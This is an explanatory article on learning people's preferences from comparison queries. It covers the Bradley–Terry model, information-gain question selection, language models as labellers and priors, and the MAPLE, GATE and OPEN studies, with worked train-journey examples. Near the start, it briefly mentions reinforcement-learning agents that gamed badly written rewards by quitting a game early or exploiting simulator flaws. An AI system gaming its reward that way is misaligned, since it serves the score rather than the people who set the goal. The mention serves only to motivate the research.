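# Learning preferences from people and language models together

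## How preferences are learned from comparisons, and where a language model can help

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what someone wants from their choices. A program shows a person two options and asks which is better (a *comparison query*). From the answers it builds a *reward function*, which gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. Researchers turned to this method because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points, and others that exploited flaws in a simulator. The survey traces the modern form of the method to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. It has since become a standard step in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Human answers are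 slow and expensive to collect, so researchers now get some answers from language models, which are cheaper but can be wrong.

Suppose Ruth wants a program to choose her train journeys, and she will answer ten comparison queries. The program describes each journey by price, duration, number of changes, hour of departure and crowding. It assumes her reward is a weighted sum of the five, with each weight a whole number from 0 to 10. That makes 11⁵, or 161,051, candidate reward functions, of which about 152,000 differ by more than a change of scale. Her ten answers have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Even if Ruth makes no mistakes and the program chooses its questions perfectly, an average of about 150 candidates will fit her answers.

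Real questions are less informative than that. Suppose she prefers a three-hour journey at £40 to an otherwise identical two-hour journey at £60. She values an hour at less than £20, but her choice is as consistent with £2 as with £19, and the program has learned nothing about how much she minds changing trains.

People also slip, so a learner needs some account of how often. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their rewards:

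P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A reward gap of 0 gives an even chance of preferring either option. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better one, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every journey's reward doesn't change these chances, because only differences count, but doubling every reward means assuming that Ruth answers more consistently. With many thousands of comparisons, engineers train a network, the *reward model*, instead of listing candidate functions. They train it to make the recorded answers as probable as possible under this formula.

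### Choosing the next question

The arithmetic is easier to follow with three hypotheses: Ruth cares only about price, only about duration, or only about changes. Before she answers, the program gives each a probability of one third, its *prior*. It then offers journey A, which is cheaper and faster, against journey B, which has fewer changes. Suppose the reward gap is 2 in favour of A under the first two hypotheses and 2 in favour of B under the third. If Ruth picks A, the program applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies each prior by the probability of her answer under that hypothesis (88%, 88% and 12%) and rescales the results to add up to one. The new probabilities, the *posterior*, are 47% for price, 47% for duration and 6% for changes. If she had picked B, the probability that she cares only about changes would have risen to 79%.

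In *active querying*, the program chooses each question by how informative the answer is expected to be, and it ranks the candidates with a score called an *acquisition function*. One such score is uncertainty about the answer, which is highest when the program's overall prediction is 50–50. Another is expected information gain, which subtracts from that uncertainty the part that would remain even if the true hypothesis were known. The table compares the question above with a useless one, in which two journeys differ only in the colour of the train.

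| Question | Chance of picking A if she cares about price / duration / changes | Uncertainty about the answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching journeys | 50% / 50% / 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| Cheap and fast against fewer changes | 88% / 88% / 12% | 0.95 bits | 0.43 bits |

Ranking questions by uncertainty about the answer puts the useless question first, because Ruth is equally likely to choose either option. Ranking by expected information gain puts it last, because all three hypotheses predict those same even odds. A question's expected gain also changes as answers arrive. After Ruth picks A, a second question of the same kind would have an expected gain of only 0.12 bits, while a question comparing a cheap, slow train with a fast, expensive one would have 0.44.

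Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) applied expected information gain at a larger scale in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They replaced the three hypotheses with an ensemble of small networks trained on top of a frozen language model, and looked for comparisons on which the networks disagreed. Choosing by expected information gain alone tended to fill a batch with near-duplicates, so they added a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen. On two previously collected sets of human labels, their method needed 33% and 68% fewer labels than random choice.

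Researchers disagree about whether a learner should ask about near-ties. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that it should, because it does not yet know which option wins, while a pair with a clear winner can wait even if the size of the gap is uncertain. Their rule scores each pair by the width of the confidence interval around its estimated gap, minus the size of the estimate. On stored human labels from Anthropic, it predicted held-out preferences better than five rival rules. They also tested a learner that always asks about the pair with the smallest estimated gap. In an artificial set of 100 pairs, including 40 near-ties that shared one direction, this learner spent its questions on the near-ties and left many of the easy pairs unsettled.

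A larger experiment found nearly the reverse. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models write responses to each prompt, estimated the reward of every response along with its uncertainty, and compared rules for choosing which two responses to label. Their own two rules select pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. They then fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules, the model outperformed versions trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random. With all the data, random choice raised the average score by 0.046, and the new rules raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. A rule based on choosing the greatest uncertainty raised it by only 0.016.

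The disagreement is partly about goals. Zhao and Jun want a reward function that ranks every pair correctly. Fine-tuning seems to benefit more from clear contrasts between a good response and a poor one. When Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models instead, the saving in pairs was smaller, and the models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. A much cruder method also did well at fine-tuning. It always paired a small model's response with a large model's, assumed the large model's was better, and gained 0.137 with no labels. For reward models, it did far worse than random choice.

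A large language model, rather than a person, answered all of these questions. It scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and chose the one with the higher average. The sixfold reduction is therefore in the number of labels needed from a model. It may carry over to human labels, but people tire and disagree in ways that this model did not, and the experiment did not test anything like learning one person's taste from ten answers.

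### How a language model labels a comparison

A *model label* is a preference judgment that a language model gives in place of a person. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, collect such labels for simulated robot arms that press buttons and open doors. Their system, RL-SaLLM-F, takes two short stretches of movement and writes out the coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target at every step. It gives both texts and a description of the task to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asks which movement serves the task better. Then it swaps the order of the texts and asks again. If GPT-4o-mini picks the same movement both times, the system keeps the label. Otherwise it discards the pair. The team also tried recording such pairs as ties, but found that the reward model learned better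 when they were discarded.

The check discarded between 34% and 38% of pairs on the four tasks with reported figures. On the button task, swapping raised the share of correct labels from 58.2% to 64.8%. No person judged the movements, so "correct" here means agreeing with the simulator's reward formula, which served as the *oracle*, the source an experiment treats as right. The paper concedes that this formula may score one failed attempt above another when a person would favor neither. The language model did badly on such pairs, which are common early in training, when most attempts fail.

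The order in which answers are shown matters for text as well. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often a model's verdict failed to reverse properly when the two answers were swapped. Over 1,120 pairs, this happened 25% of the time with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with a small Qwen model and 76% with Llama3-8B-Instruct. Keeping only the pairs whose verdicts reversed properly would leave about a quarter of the data for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

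Passing the check is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it looks. A judge that tossed a fair coin each time would agree with itself on half of all pairs and be right on half of those. In the complete robot system without the swap, the model labelled 63% of the button pairs correctly. If its mistakes in the two orders had been independent, it would have contradicted itself on about 47% of pairs. The actual discard rate was 37%, so some wrong labels probably passed the check.

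Researchers have been mixing human and model labels for a few years. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained a chatbot with a method they called Constitutional AI, which divided the labelling by subject. People compared responses for helpfulness, while a language model compared them for harmlessness, guided by a short list of written principles. The team then trained one preference model on both sets of labels. Because the division was fixed in advance, nobody had to decide case by case whether the language model could be trusted.

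### Four places for a language model

Labelling is one of four jobs that a language model could do for Ruth. The earliest in the process is supplying the prior. Suppose she writes that money is tight this year, and the model assigns an 80% probability to price mattering most to her, and 10% each to duration and changes. If the model has misread her and she minds changes most, her first answer in favour of the more direct train raises the probability for changes from 10% to 45%, and a second such answer raises it to 86%. With an even prior, it would have reached 79% after one answer, so making up for the misreading takes roughly one question in ten. If the model had given changes a probability of zero, no number of answers could have raised it. MAPLE is a system that does this job, starting from a person's written instructions and correcting them by comparisons.

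A language model can also choose or word the questions. Expected information gain can only rank questions that someone has already written. A language model might suggest asking whether Ruth travels with a bicycle, a feature the program never included. An uninformative question wastes a turn but doesn't distort the data, unless its wording nudges her towards an answer.

When a language model labels comparisons itself, its mistakes go straight into the training data. The remaining job for a model is to decide which comparisons a person should see, and mistakes there can stay hidden. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) describes a simple version, in which the language model being trained requests a label only where its prediction is uncertain and trains on its own predicted label elsewhere. In a test on a stored dataset, this matched the standard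 method with about half the usual queries. The method's weakness is that a comparison never reaches a person if the model is confident but wrong about it.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Ruth taps the wrong journey while running for a bus. Mistakes like hers are *random label noise*. They don't consistently favour one option, so collecting more labels reduces their effect. Human labels contain a good deal of this noise. Melo and colleagues put agreement between labellers at 60% to 75% for this kind of work, although some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste. If each labeller is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of eleven labellers is right 92% of the time.

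*Systematic error* pushes verdicts in the same direction on similar cases, so a vote among copies of the same judge doesn't reduce it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of chatbot answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 for giving the same verdict when asked again, yet heavily favoured one position on the page. Qwen's verdicts split about 69 to 31 between the two positions, where a neutral judge's would split 50 to 50. Someone who checked only repeatability would have rated Qwen highly.

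Swapping the order deals with this lean, whose direction is hard to predict. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where models compared summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the second option in 83% of the cases in which order affected the verdict, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini leaned the other way, with the first answer winning on 21 of 29 questions. Norman and colleagues, using a different set of comparisons, measured a lean of only four percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5. A correction based on one task may therefore be useless or harmful on another.

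A bias towards longer answers is harder to correct, because swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which is longer. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and had twelve judges compare the same pairs in both orders. Ten of the twelve favoured the longer answer more often than the human annotators did. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, report almost no effect of length, with correlations below 0.011 for every judge, but they correlated length with the judge's verdict alone. A judge indifferent to length would still sometimes disagree with people who prefer short answers, so the comparison with people is the relevant measure for learning what people want.

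It is less certain that language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. Mikhailov and colleagues saw this favouritism in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the apparent preference disappeared after controlling for other differences.

We can use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate how a consistent bias affects a learner. Suppose a language model answers in Ruth's place and picks the faster train over the cheaper one in seven pairs out of ten, although she would rather save money. The program weighs two hypotheses, that she prefers speed or that she prefers savings, with a reward gap of 1 either way, and it treats the three answers favouring savings as random errors. Each answer multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, in favour of the hypothesis it supports. Seven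 answers against three give odds of e⁴, or 55 to 1, in favour of speed, so the program is 98% confident in the wrong hypothesis after ten labels, and further batches with the same bias would make it more confident. The program has a *misspecified model* of its source because it assumes the errors are random when they are biased. Ruth's own answers on some of the same pairs can reveal the bias, which more labels from the language model cannot do. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a few human labels to correct a large number of model labels, builds on such overlap.

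## A person's instructions as a starting estimate, corrected by comparisons (MAPLE)

A language model's prior is used only once, and each answer Ruth gives reduces its influence, so a mistaken prior does less lasting damage than a steady supply of biased labels. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) relies on this in a system that plans routes from a person's written instructions.

### From a sentence to a set of weights

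MAPLE scores each route on a list of named concepts, such as safety, speed and scenery. A separate mapping model supplies a number for how far the route satisfies each concept, and the reward is again a weighted sum:

r(route) = w₁ × c₁(route) + w₂ × c₂(route) + …

The program has to learn only the weights. Because each weight belongs to a named concept, Ruth could read the list and object to any entry that looks wrong. But if no concept covers tunnels, her answers can't teach the program that she wants to avoid them. Mahmud and colleagues leave missing concepts outside their scope, though they sketch remedies, such as prompting the language model to add one. In their experiments, they fixed the concepts in advance.

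To get the prior, the program sends the language model a prompt with a description of the task, the list of concepts, the person's instructions and a few examples of instructions paired with weights. The language model replies with one weight per concept. The program repeats the request at a setting that makes the replies vary, and so collects a set of possible weights. Any candidate w then receives a prior probability that falls with its average distance from that set:

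P(w | instructions) ∝ e^(−β_L × average distance from w to the sampled weights)

The constant β_L controls how much the language model's estimate counts. Suppose three replies give speed and scenery the weights (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3). The candidate (0.8, 0.2) is on average 0.09 away from these replies, and the candidate (0.2, 0.8) is on average 0.85 away. If β_L is 2.9, the first candidate is about nine times as probable as the second.

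When an instruction has two readings, the formula can make a compromise between them as likely as either one, even if none of the replies described that compromise. Suppose half the replies put all the weight on speed and half put it all on scenery. Every compromise has the same average straight-line distance from the replies as the two extremes do, so the prior makes a driver who cares equally about both just as likely as one who cares only about speed or only about scenery.

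Mahmud and colleagues also tried asking for a range for each weight, with equal probability inside the ranges and none outside. This is risky, because comparisons can't raise the probability of a candidate that starts at zero. Even if each of ten ranges had an independent 95% chance of containing the true weight, all ten would do so only 60% of the time. Sampling individual weights worked better in both test environments.

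After each comparison, the program multiplies the prior by the Bradley–Terry probability of all the answers so far:

P(w | answers, instructions) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | instructions)

MAPLE can't update every possible combination of ten continuous weights one at a time, as it could with three hypotheses. It draws a sample from this product by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk through the possible weights that spends time in each region in proportion to its probability. It draws a new sample after every answer and uses it to choose the next question.

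The person can also explain an answer, for instance by saying that route A looks safer. The program adds the explanation to the original instructions on the language model's side of the product. Multiplying the two sides treats them as independent evidence about the weights, which is doubtful here. If Ruth chooses the safer route and then says she chose it for safety, the program may count part of the same information twice. Multiplying also assumes that both sides describe the same goal. If they don't, the program can arrive at weights that neither side supports.

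### What it takes to overturn a wrong estimate

Suppose Ruth writes that she wants an easy drive to the coast. The language model interprets this as a request for speed and estimates odds of 9 to 1 that she values speed over scenery. In fact, she would happily take the longer road by the cliffs. If the two options in each comparison differ in reward by 1, each answer in favour of scenery divides the odds by about 2.7. The table shows how the odds in favour of speed change from two starting points.

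| Answers favouring scenery | Starting at 9 to 1 | Starting at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.41 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 to 1 | 0.15 to 1 |

Ruth has to contradict the original estimate three times to overturn it, and the softer one twice. Halving β_L in MAPLE's formula softens the estimate in exactly this way. Because β_L is in an exponent, halving it takes the square root of the odds, which reduces them from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. Doubling β_L would square the original odds to 81 to 1, and Ruth would have to contradict the estimate five times.

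In practice she would need more questions than that, because with a reward gap of 1 she picks the scenic route only 73% of the time, and each wrong answer cancels a correct one. On average, it takes 6.5 questions for correct answers to outnumber wrong ones by three, and 4.3 to outnumber them by two. For someone who has agreed to ten questions, correcting a confident misreading takes most of the session.

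Softening the prior slows the program down when the language model's estimate of her preferences is correct. Starting from 3 to 1, the program needs one supporting answer to reach 8 to 1, roughly where the stronger prior began. The choice therefore depends on how often such estimates are right. Starting odds of 9 to 1 suit a model that is right nine times in ten, and 3 to 1 suits one that is right three times in four.

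### Tests with simulated people

Mahmud and colleagues tested MAPLE on two tasks without human participants. In the first, the program planned car routes on OpenStreetMap data for the United States, using ten concepts that included safety, scenery, travel time and nearby charging stations. Each simulated person had a set of true weights and a written description generated from those weights. Fifty of these templates had clear instructions, and 50 had looser, conversational ones, such as a plan for an unhurried weekend drive with the family. The second task, HomeGrid, put a robot in a small simulated house and used five concepts, all things to avoid, such as walls or leaving bottles on the floor.

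This design makes the instructions more reliable than real ones would be. Even if a conversational description is vague, it is based on the true weights, whereas Ruth might write that she is in no hurry and then resent every extra minute.

The baseline was B-REX, a 2020 method that samples from a posterior over reward weights using comparisons alone. For the main results, MAPLE chose its questions at random, so that better question selection could not explain the difference. The table gives the results for conversational instructions after five comparisons. *Accuracy* is the share of unseen comparisons that the learned weights predict correctly. The *cost gap* is how much more a plan made with the learned weights costs than one made with the true weights, when the true weights are used to calculate both costs.

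| Source of the prior | Routes: accuracy | Routes: cost gap | HomeGrid: accuracy | HomeGrid: cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (B-REX) | 0.79 | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.40 ± 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.34 ± 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.67 ± 0.13 |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 0.85 | 0.27 ± 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.55 ± 0.14 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.86 | 0.26 ± 0.05 | 0.87 | 1.00 ± 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.89 ± 0.20 |
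| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.83 | 3.90 ± 0.66 |

On the routing task, every language model cut the cost gap by about half or more. Even Mistral-7B, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, was competitive. With instructions alone, MAPLE did better than B-REX did with ten comparisons, although B-REX came closer as it received more comparisons.

The HomeGrid comparison is less fair to the other methods. After each answer, the simulated person named the concept that had mattered most, and only MAPLE could use this information. With only five concepts, naming one revealed a lot, so it is hard to tell how much of MAPLE's gain came from the initial instructions.

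GPT-4o-mini's estimates made results worse on HomeGrid. The cost gap was 3.90, against 1.40 for B-REX, which uses comparisons without a language model. Mahmud and colleagues traced this to badly wrong weights for certain instructions, which five comparisons were not enough to correct. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was slightly higher than B-REX's. A likely reason is that the accuracy test uses ready-made paths, while a planner searches for the path that the learned weights score highest. If those weights reward leaving bottles on the floor, the mistake may hardly affect the ready-made paths, but the planner will leave bottles there whenever it can. A trial on the other task, choosing routes, would not have exposed the problem either, because GPT-4o-mini did well on it.

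Another measurement casts some doubt on how much the comparisons corrected the starting estimate. Mahmud and colleagues tracked the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. On the routing task, the angle barely changed as answers arrived, and they concluded that the comparisons mostly adjusted the overall size of the weights. Size affects how confidently the program predicts a choice, but not which of two routes scores higher. The routing results are therefore good evidence that an accurate initial reading of the instructions reduces the number of questions needed, but much weaker evidence that comparisons can correct an inaccurate one.

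### How strongly to hold the estimate

The language models in these tests date from 2024. Later models may well read instructions better, but evidence from related tasks suggests that their stated confidence is still unreliable. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had ever smoked 100 cigarettes. The models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but letting a model reason for longer did not consistently improve results.

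If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the true value 44% of the time is less than a third as wide as it should be. Hobor and colleagues could largely correct this by setting aside 30% of the responses, measuring how far off they were, and widening the other ranges accordingly. A route planner could similarly check how often past users' answers contradicted the first estimate and set β_L to match.

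*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) comes closer to MAPLE's situation. It studies regression, in which a program learns weights on named features to predict a number, such as the sale price of a house. A language model proposed a starting value for each weight, and the program then learned from as few as 20 examples. Zou and Liu tested this on 18 outside problems selected by a rule fixed in advance. Compared with the best prior that used no language model, the language model's values clearly reduced prediction error on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and increased it on four, by 8.8% to 57%.

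The average of 20 replies from the same model was no more accurate than a single reply, because the replies shared their errors. Replies to paraphrased prompts and replies from another company's model shared them too. A method that multiplied 20 such replies together as independent evidence would become very confident without justification. MAPLE avoids this because its formula uses the average distance to the replies, so adding replies does not by itself make the prior more concentrated. But replies that agree closely still produce a more concentrated prior than scattered replies would, and they may agree only because they share a mistake.

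One remedy is to try different strengths for the prior and keep the one under which the observed data are most probable. In a test where Zou and Liu drew the true weights at random, so that the language model's estimate was bound to be wrong, this cut the harm about fourfold relative to a standard uninformative prior. On a problem about air quality, it reduced the harm from 17.5% to 4.3%. Where the estimates were good, it lowered accuracy by between 0.5% and 2.5%. An all-or-nothing test, meant to reject bad estimates outright, was less dependable and accepted the harmful air-quality estimate every time.

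A mixture of two priors, one from the language model and one that ignores it, did better than that test. The program shifts weight between them as evidence arrives. In Ruth's case, suppose it starts with equal weight on the language model's prior, which favours speed 9 to 1, and on an even prior. Three answers in favour of scenery reduce the weight on the language model's prior from 50% to 22%. If that prior also covers safety and tolls, the program will now rely on it less for those too, which a fixed β_L doesn't allow. On Zou and Liu's outside problems, the mixture's error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best available method. However, ten choices between routes carry less information than 20 numerical examples, so a program might take longer to detect that its prior is wrong.

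Weakening the whole estimate also throws away the parts that are right. If Ruth is explicit about tolls but doesn't mention scenery, a program should keep its confidence about tolls. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to robot arms that learn first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. Someone demonstrating how to carry a coffee cup may keep it upright but pay little attention to how near it passes to another person. The robot looks for such neglected features in the demonstrations. It makes its prior flat for those features, so that choosing questions by information gain favours them, and keeps what it learned about the others. A language model also judges which features are irrelevant, and the prior holds their weights near zero.

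In simulation, plans learned this way scored 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The standard method started from the unmodified estimate. When the robot wrongly treated a well-taught feature as neglected, it started at a disadvantage because it had discarded correct information.

Merker and colleagues also ran the comparison with twelve participants, and the selective prior again recovered the reward better after ten questions. They told the participants which goals to pursue and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore supports flattening the right parts of a prior, but it did not test whether the robot could identify those parts. The equivalent step for MAPLE would be to separate what the instructions state from the language model's guesses, and to apply a smaller β_L to the guesses.

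### Choosing a question the person can answer

A comparison also wastes a turn if the person can't decide. MAPLE lets people skip a question and say why it was hard, and it uses those remarks to choose the next question. It first ranks the available pairs of routes by an acquisition function. It then shows the top ten to a language model, one at a time and in order, along with the earlier remarks. The person gets the first pair that the language model judges answerable, or the top-ranked pair if the model rejects all ten.

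To see how much this screening can help, let *a* be the share of questions that the person can answer. Let Y₁ be the chance that the language model accepts an answerable question, and Y₀ the chance that it rejects an unanswerable one. It then rejects any given question with probability

R = a(1 − Y₁) + (1 − a)Y₀

and the chance that it accepts an answerable question within K attempts is

success rate = a × Y₁ × (1 − R^K) / (1 − R)

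The fraction is the sum of the probabilities that the first accepted question is ranked first, second, and so on. With K = 10, the list's finite length makes little difference.

On the routing task, people could answer about 64% of the questions. Gemini-1.5-Pro accepted 72% of the answerable questions and rejected 62% of the unanswerable ones. Out of 100 questions, it would accept 46 of the 64 answerable ones and 14 of the 36 unanswerable ones, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.77. Mahmud and colleagues observed a rate of 0.58.

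The discrepancy arose because the questions at the top of the ranking were harder than average. Without screening, the simulated people could answer only 43% of them. With *a* at 0.43, the formula gives 0.59, very close to the observed rate. This is a useful check on the formula, but the rate could not have been forecast this way, because the 43% came from running the system.

The ranking score probably explains why those questions were hard. MAPLE uses the *variation ratio*, which is the probability of the less likely answer, averaged over the sampled sets of weights. The published formula gives the earlier train question with matching journeys 0.50, the maximum. The question that divides Ruth's possible priorities gets only 0.12, because each set of weights makes one answer much more likely. The score therefore favours near-ties. On this task, the simulated person declined to answer when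 two routes were too close on the concepts that mattered most to them, so the ranking tended to promote questions that the language model then had to filter out. Mahmud and colleagues note that other acquisition functions would also work in MAPLE. Expected information gain would have ranked these two questions in the opposite order.

The next table uses their measurements to compare the five language models on routing, with *a* = 0.43. The last two columns are calculated from the formula above and a companion formula for the chance of selecting the highest-ranked question that the person can answer.

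| Screening model | Unanswerable questions rejected | Answerable questions accepted | Success rate | Best answerable question chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 43% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 65% | 41% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 48% | 45% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 50% | 78% | 54% | 47% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 62% | 72% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 43% | 64% | 35% |

Screening improves the success rate only if Y₀ and Y₁ add up to more than 1. Mistral-7B did not meet this condition on either task, although it had supplied good priors. GPT-4o would get the most answers, but it rejects more than half of the answerable questions, often including the best one. Mahmud and colleagues chose Gemini-1.5-Pro.

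With screening, MAPLE got about 17 answers to 30 routing questions instead of 13, and it predicted preferences noticeably better. On HomeGrid, people could answer only about a fifth of the top-ranked questions. Screening added one to three answers over 30 questions there, and accuracy changed little.

A fixed threshold only approximates how difficult people find a question, but people do notice when a system takes difficulty into account. Participants in the user study for *CRED* (2026), another method for choosing comparisons, found its questions easier to evaluate than those of rival methods. Merker and colleagues made questions easier by telling people which feature the robot was uncertain about, which also improved what the robot learned in ten questions. In their simulations with a single neglected feature, though, the benefit peaked early and then declined. If Ruth attends only to scenery,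 her answers can't show how much extra driving she would accept for it.

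## Studies with real people (GATE, OPEN and QuickLAP)

In MAPLE's tests, a program wrote each simulated person's instructions from that person's true weights. Real people sometimes contradict themselves. In a study of what counts as a valid email address, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

### A language model as the interviewer (GATE)

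Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) report that case in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They wanted to know whether an interview would work better than written instructions. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), OpenAI's GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes the next question, and the person answers freely. GPT-4 then reads the whole transcript and predicts how that person will decide new cases.

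The study had 388 participants and three tasks: choosing online articles to read, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which strings look like email addresses. Each participant spent up to five minutes on one task with one method, then answered yes or no to a set of test cases. GPT-4 asked some people open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented examples to judge. The main comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. On the article task, two more groups labelled real articles. One group's articles were chosen at random, and the other's were taken from 15 clusters in turn to cover varied topics.

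Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer, minus the probability it had given before the person said anything. They tracked this gain minute by minute, so a method scored higher if it learned quickly. Every style of interview produced a gain on every task, although on the email task the gain was statistically significant only for the invented examples. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs on all three tasks, but the sample was too small to be sure of this for the bread task. On the article task, interviews did significantly better than labelling, and open-ended questions did best.

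Participants found the interviews no harder than writing a paragraph, and often easier. They also overestimated how well their paragraphs covered their preferences. On the article task, they rated this coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. On the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information, though the difference may be noise.

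The measure can reward overconfidence. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Ruth would read an article. A prediction of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, because it scores 0.7 if she says yes and 0.3 if she says no. A prediction of 1.0 scores 0.70 on average. An interview could therefore raise the score by making GPT-4 more confident, without giving it any new information about her. Li and colleagues also used a measure that depends only on whether GPT-4 gives higher probabilities to the cases people accept than to those they reject. The interviews still generally did better, but the gains were smaller and less certain.

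GATE also checked whether being interviewed changes what people want. Participants' answers to the test cases looked much the same whether they had talked to GPT-4 or written a paragraph. The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 playing the participants, to see whether simulated people would have been enough. Methods that did well with simulated people generally did well with real ones on the article and email tasks, but not on the bread task.

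### Dividing the work with a Bayesian rule (OPEN)

In GATE, GPT-4 chooses the questions by following written instructions, without calculating how much each question would reveal. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduces OPEN, a system that chooses questions by their expected information gain and uses GPT-4 only for the parts that need language.

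In its test, OPEN learned which news articles a person would like. GPT-4 first lists ten topics, such as politics, science and cooking, and ranks them by how much they are likely to matter. The ranking sets the prior, in which each topic's weight has a bell curve centred on zero and higher-ranked topics have wider curves. Politics can therefore count for more, in either direction, than a lower-ranked topic. Unlike MAPLE's prior, this one doesn't include a guess about whether Ruth likes politics.

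Each question compares two imaginary articles, and each article combines two topics. Ten topics make 45 such combinations and 990 possible comparisons. The program calculates the expected information gain of each comparison and picks the one with the highest. GPT-4 then turns that pair into two invented headlines, each with a sentence of description. When Ruth chooses one, the program updates its estimate of her weights with the Bradley–Terry formula. The program predicts her choice between real articles by having GPT-4 rate each article on the ten topics and then adding up the weighted ratings.

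Handa and colleagues recruited 255 people in six groups of 39 to 48. Each person spent five minutes answering questions, then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. The score was the improvement in accuracy since the start of the interview, added up over time. One group used the complete system, and the others used versions with one or more parts replaced, to show what each part contributes.

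The complete system scored highest. When GPT-4 chose the comparisons itself, using the same ten topics, the score fell even though the Bayesian model still made the predictions. The score also fell when OPEN chose the questions and GPT-4 predicted the answers from the transcript, so keeping an explicit record of the weights helps as well. A third group saw the lists of topics without GPT-4's headlines and did significantly worse, and one participant in it wrote, "I was thoroughly confused".

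Another group answered GPT-4's open-ended questions, much as in GATE. GPT-4 predicted far better from these answers than from answers to comparisons, however the comparisons were chosen. A free answer can cover several topics, while a choice between two articles carries at most one bit of information. But OPEN's Bayesian model can't use free answers, and the complete system still predicted better from choices between articles than GPT-4 did from open-ended answers.

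One reason a language model alone may choose questions badly is that it has to find out how much each topic matters, and a ranking doesn't show this. Suppose Ruth ranks science first, then cooking, politics and sport, and must choose between an article on the science of sport and one on the politics of food. If her weights for the four topics are 5, 2, 1 and 0, she picks the first article, by 5 to 3. If they are 3, 2.5, 2 and 0, she picks the second, by 4.5 to 3, although her ranking hasn't changed. When Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the topics themselves, predictions based on those rankings were less accurate than predictions from the learned weights.

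GPT-4's comparisons did little to reveal these weights. One participant complained that the questions should have compared their earlier choices with each other. Selecting questions by expected information gain produces such comparisons automatically, because it favours any comparison for which the remaining candidates predict different answers. GPT-4 has no list of candidates to check. Some participants also found its open-ended questions repetitive, and one felt that the chatbot had its own "agenda".

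The prompt may be partly to blame, because it told GPT-4 to "go for breadth rather than depth" and to cover aspects that earlier questions had not. A model that followed those instructions would avoid returning to topics Ruth had already chosen. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the study is better evidence for keeping explicit weights than for any fixed limit on how well language models ask questions.

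Participants also misjudged how well the questions covered their preferences. Those who answered GPT-4's comparisons thought at first that the coverage was good, but their ratings dropped significantly once they saw the test articles.

### Combining remarks with steering (QuickLAP)

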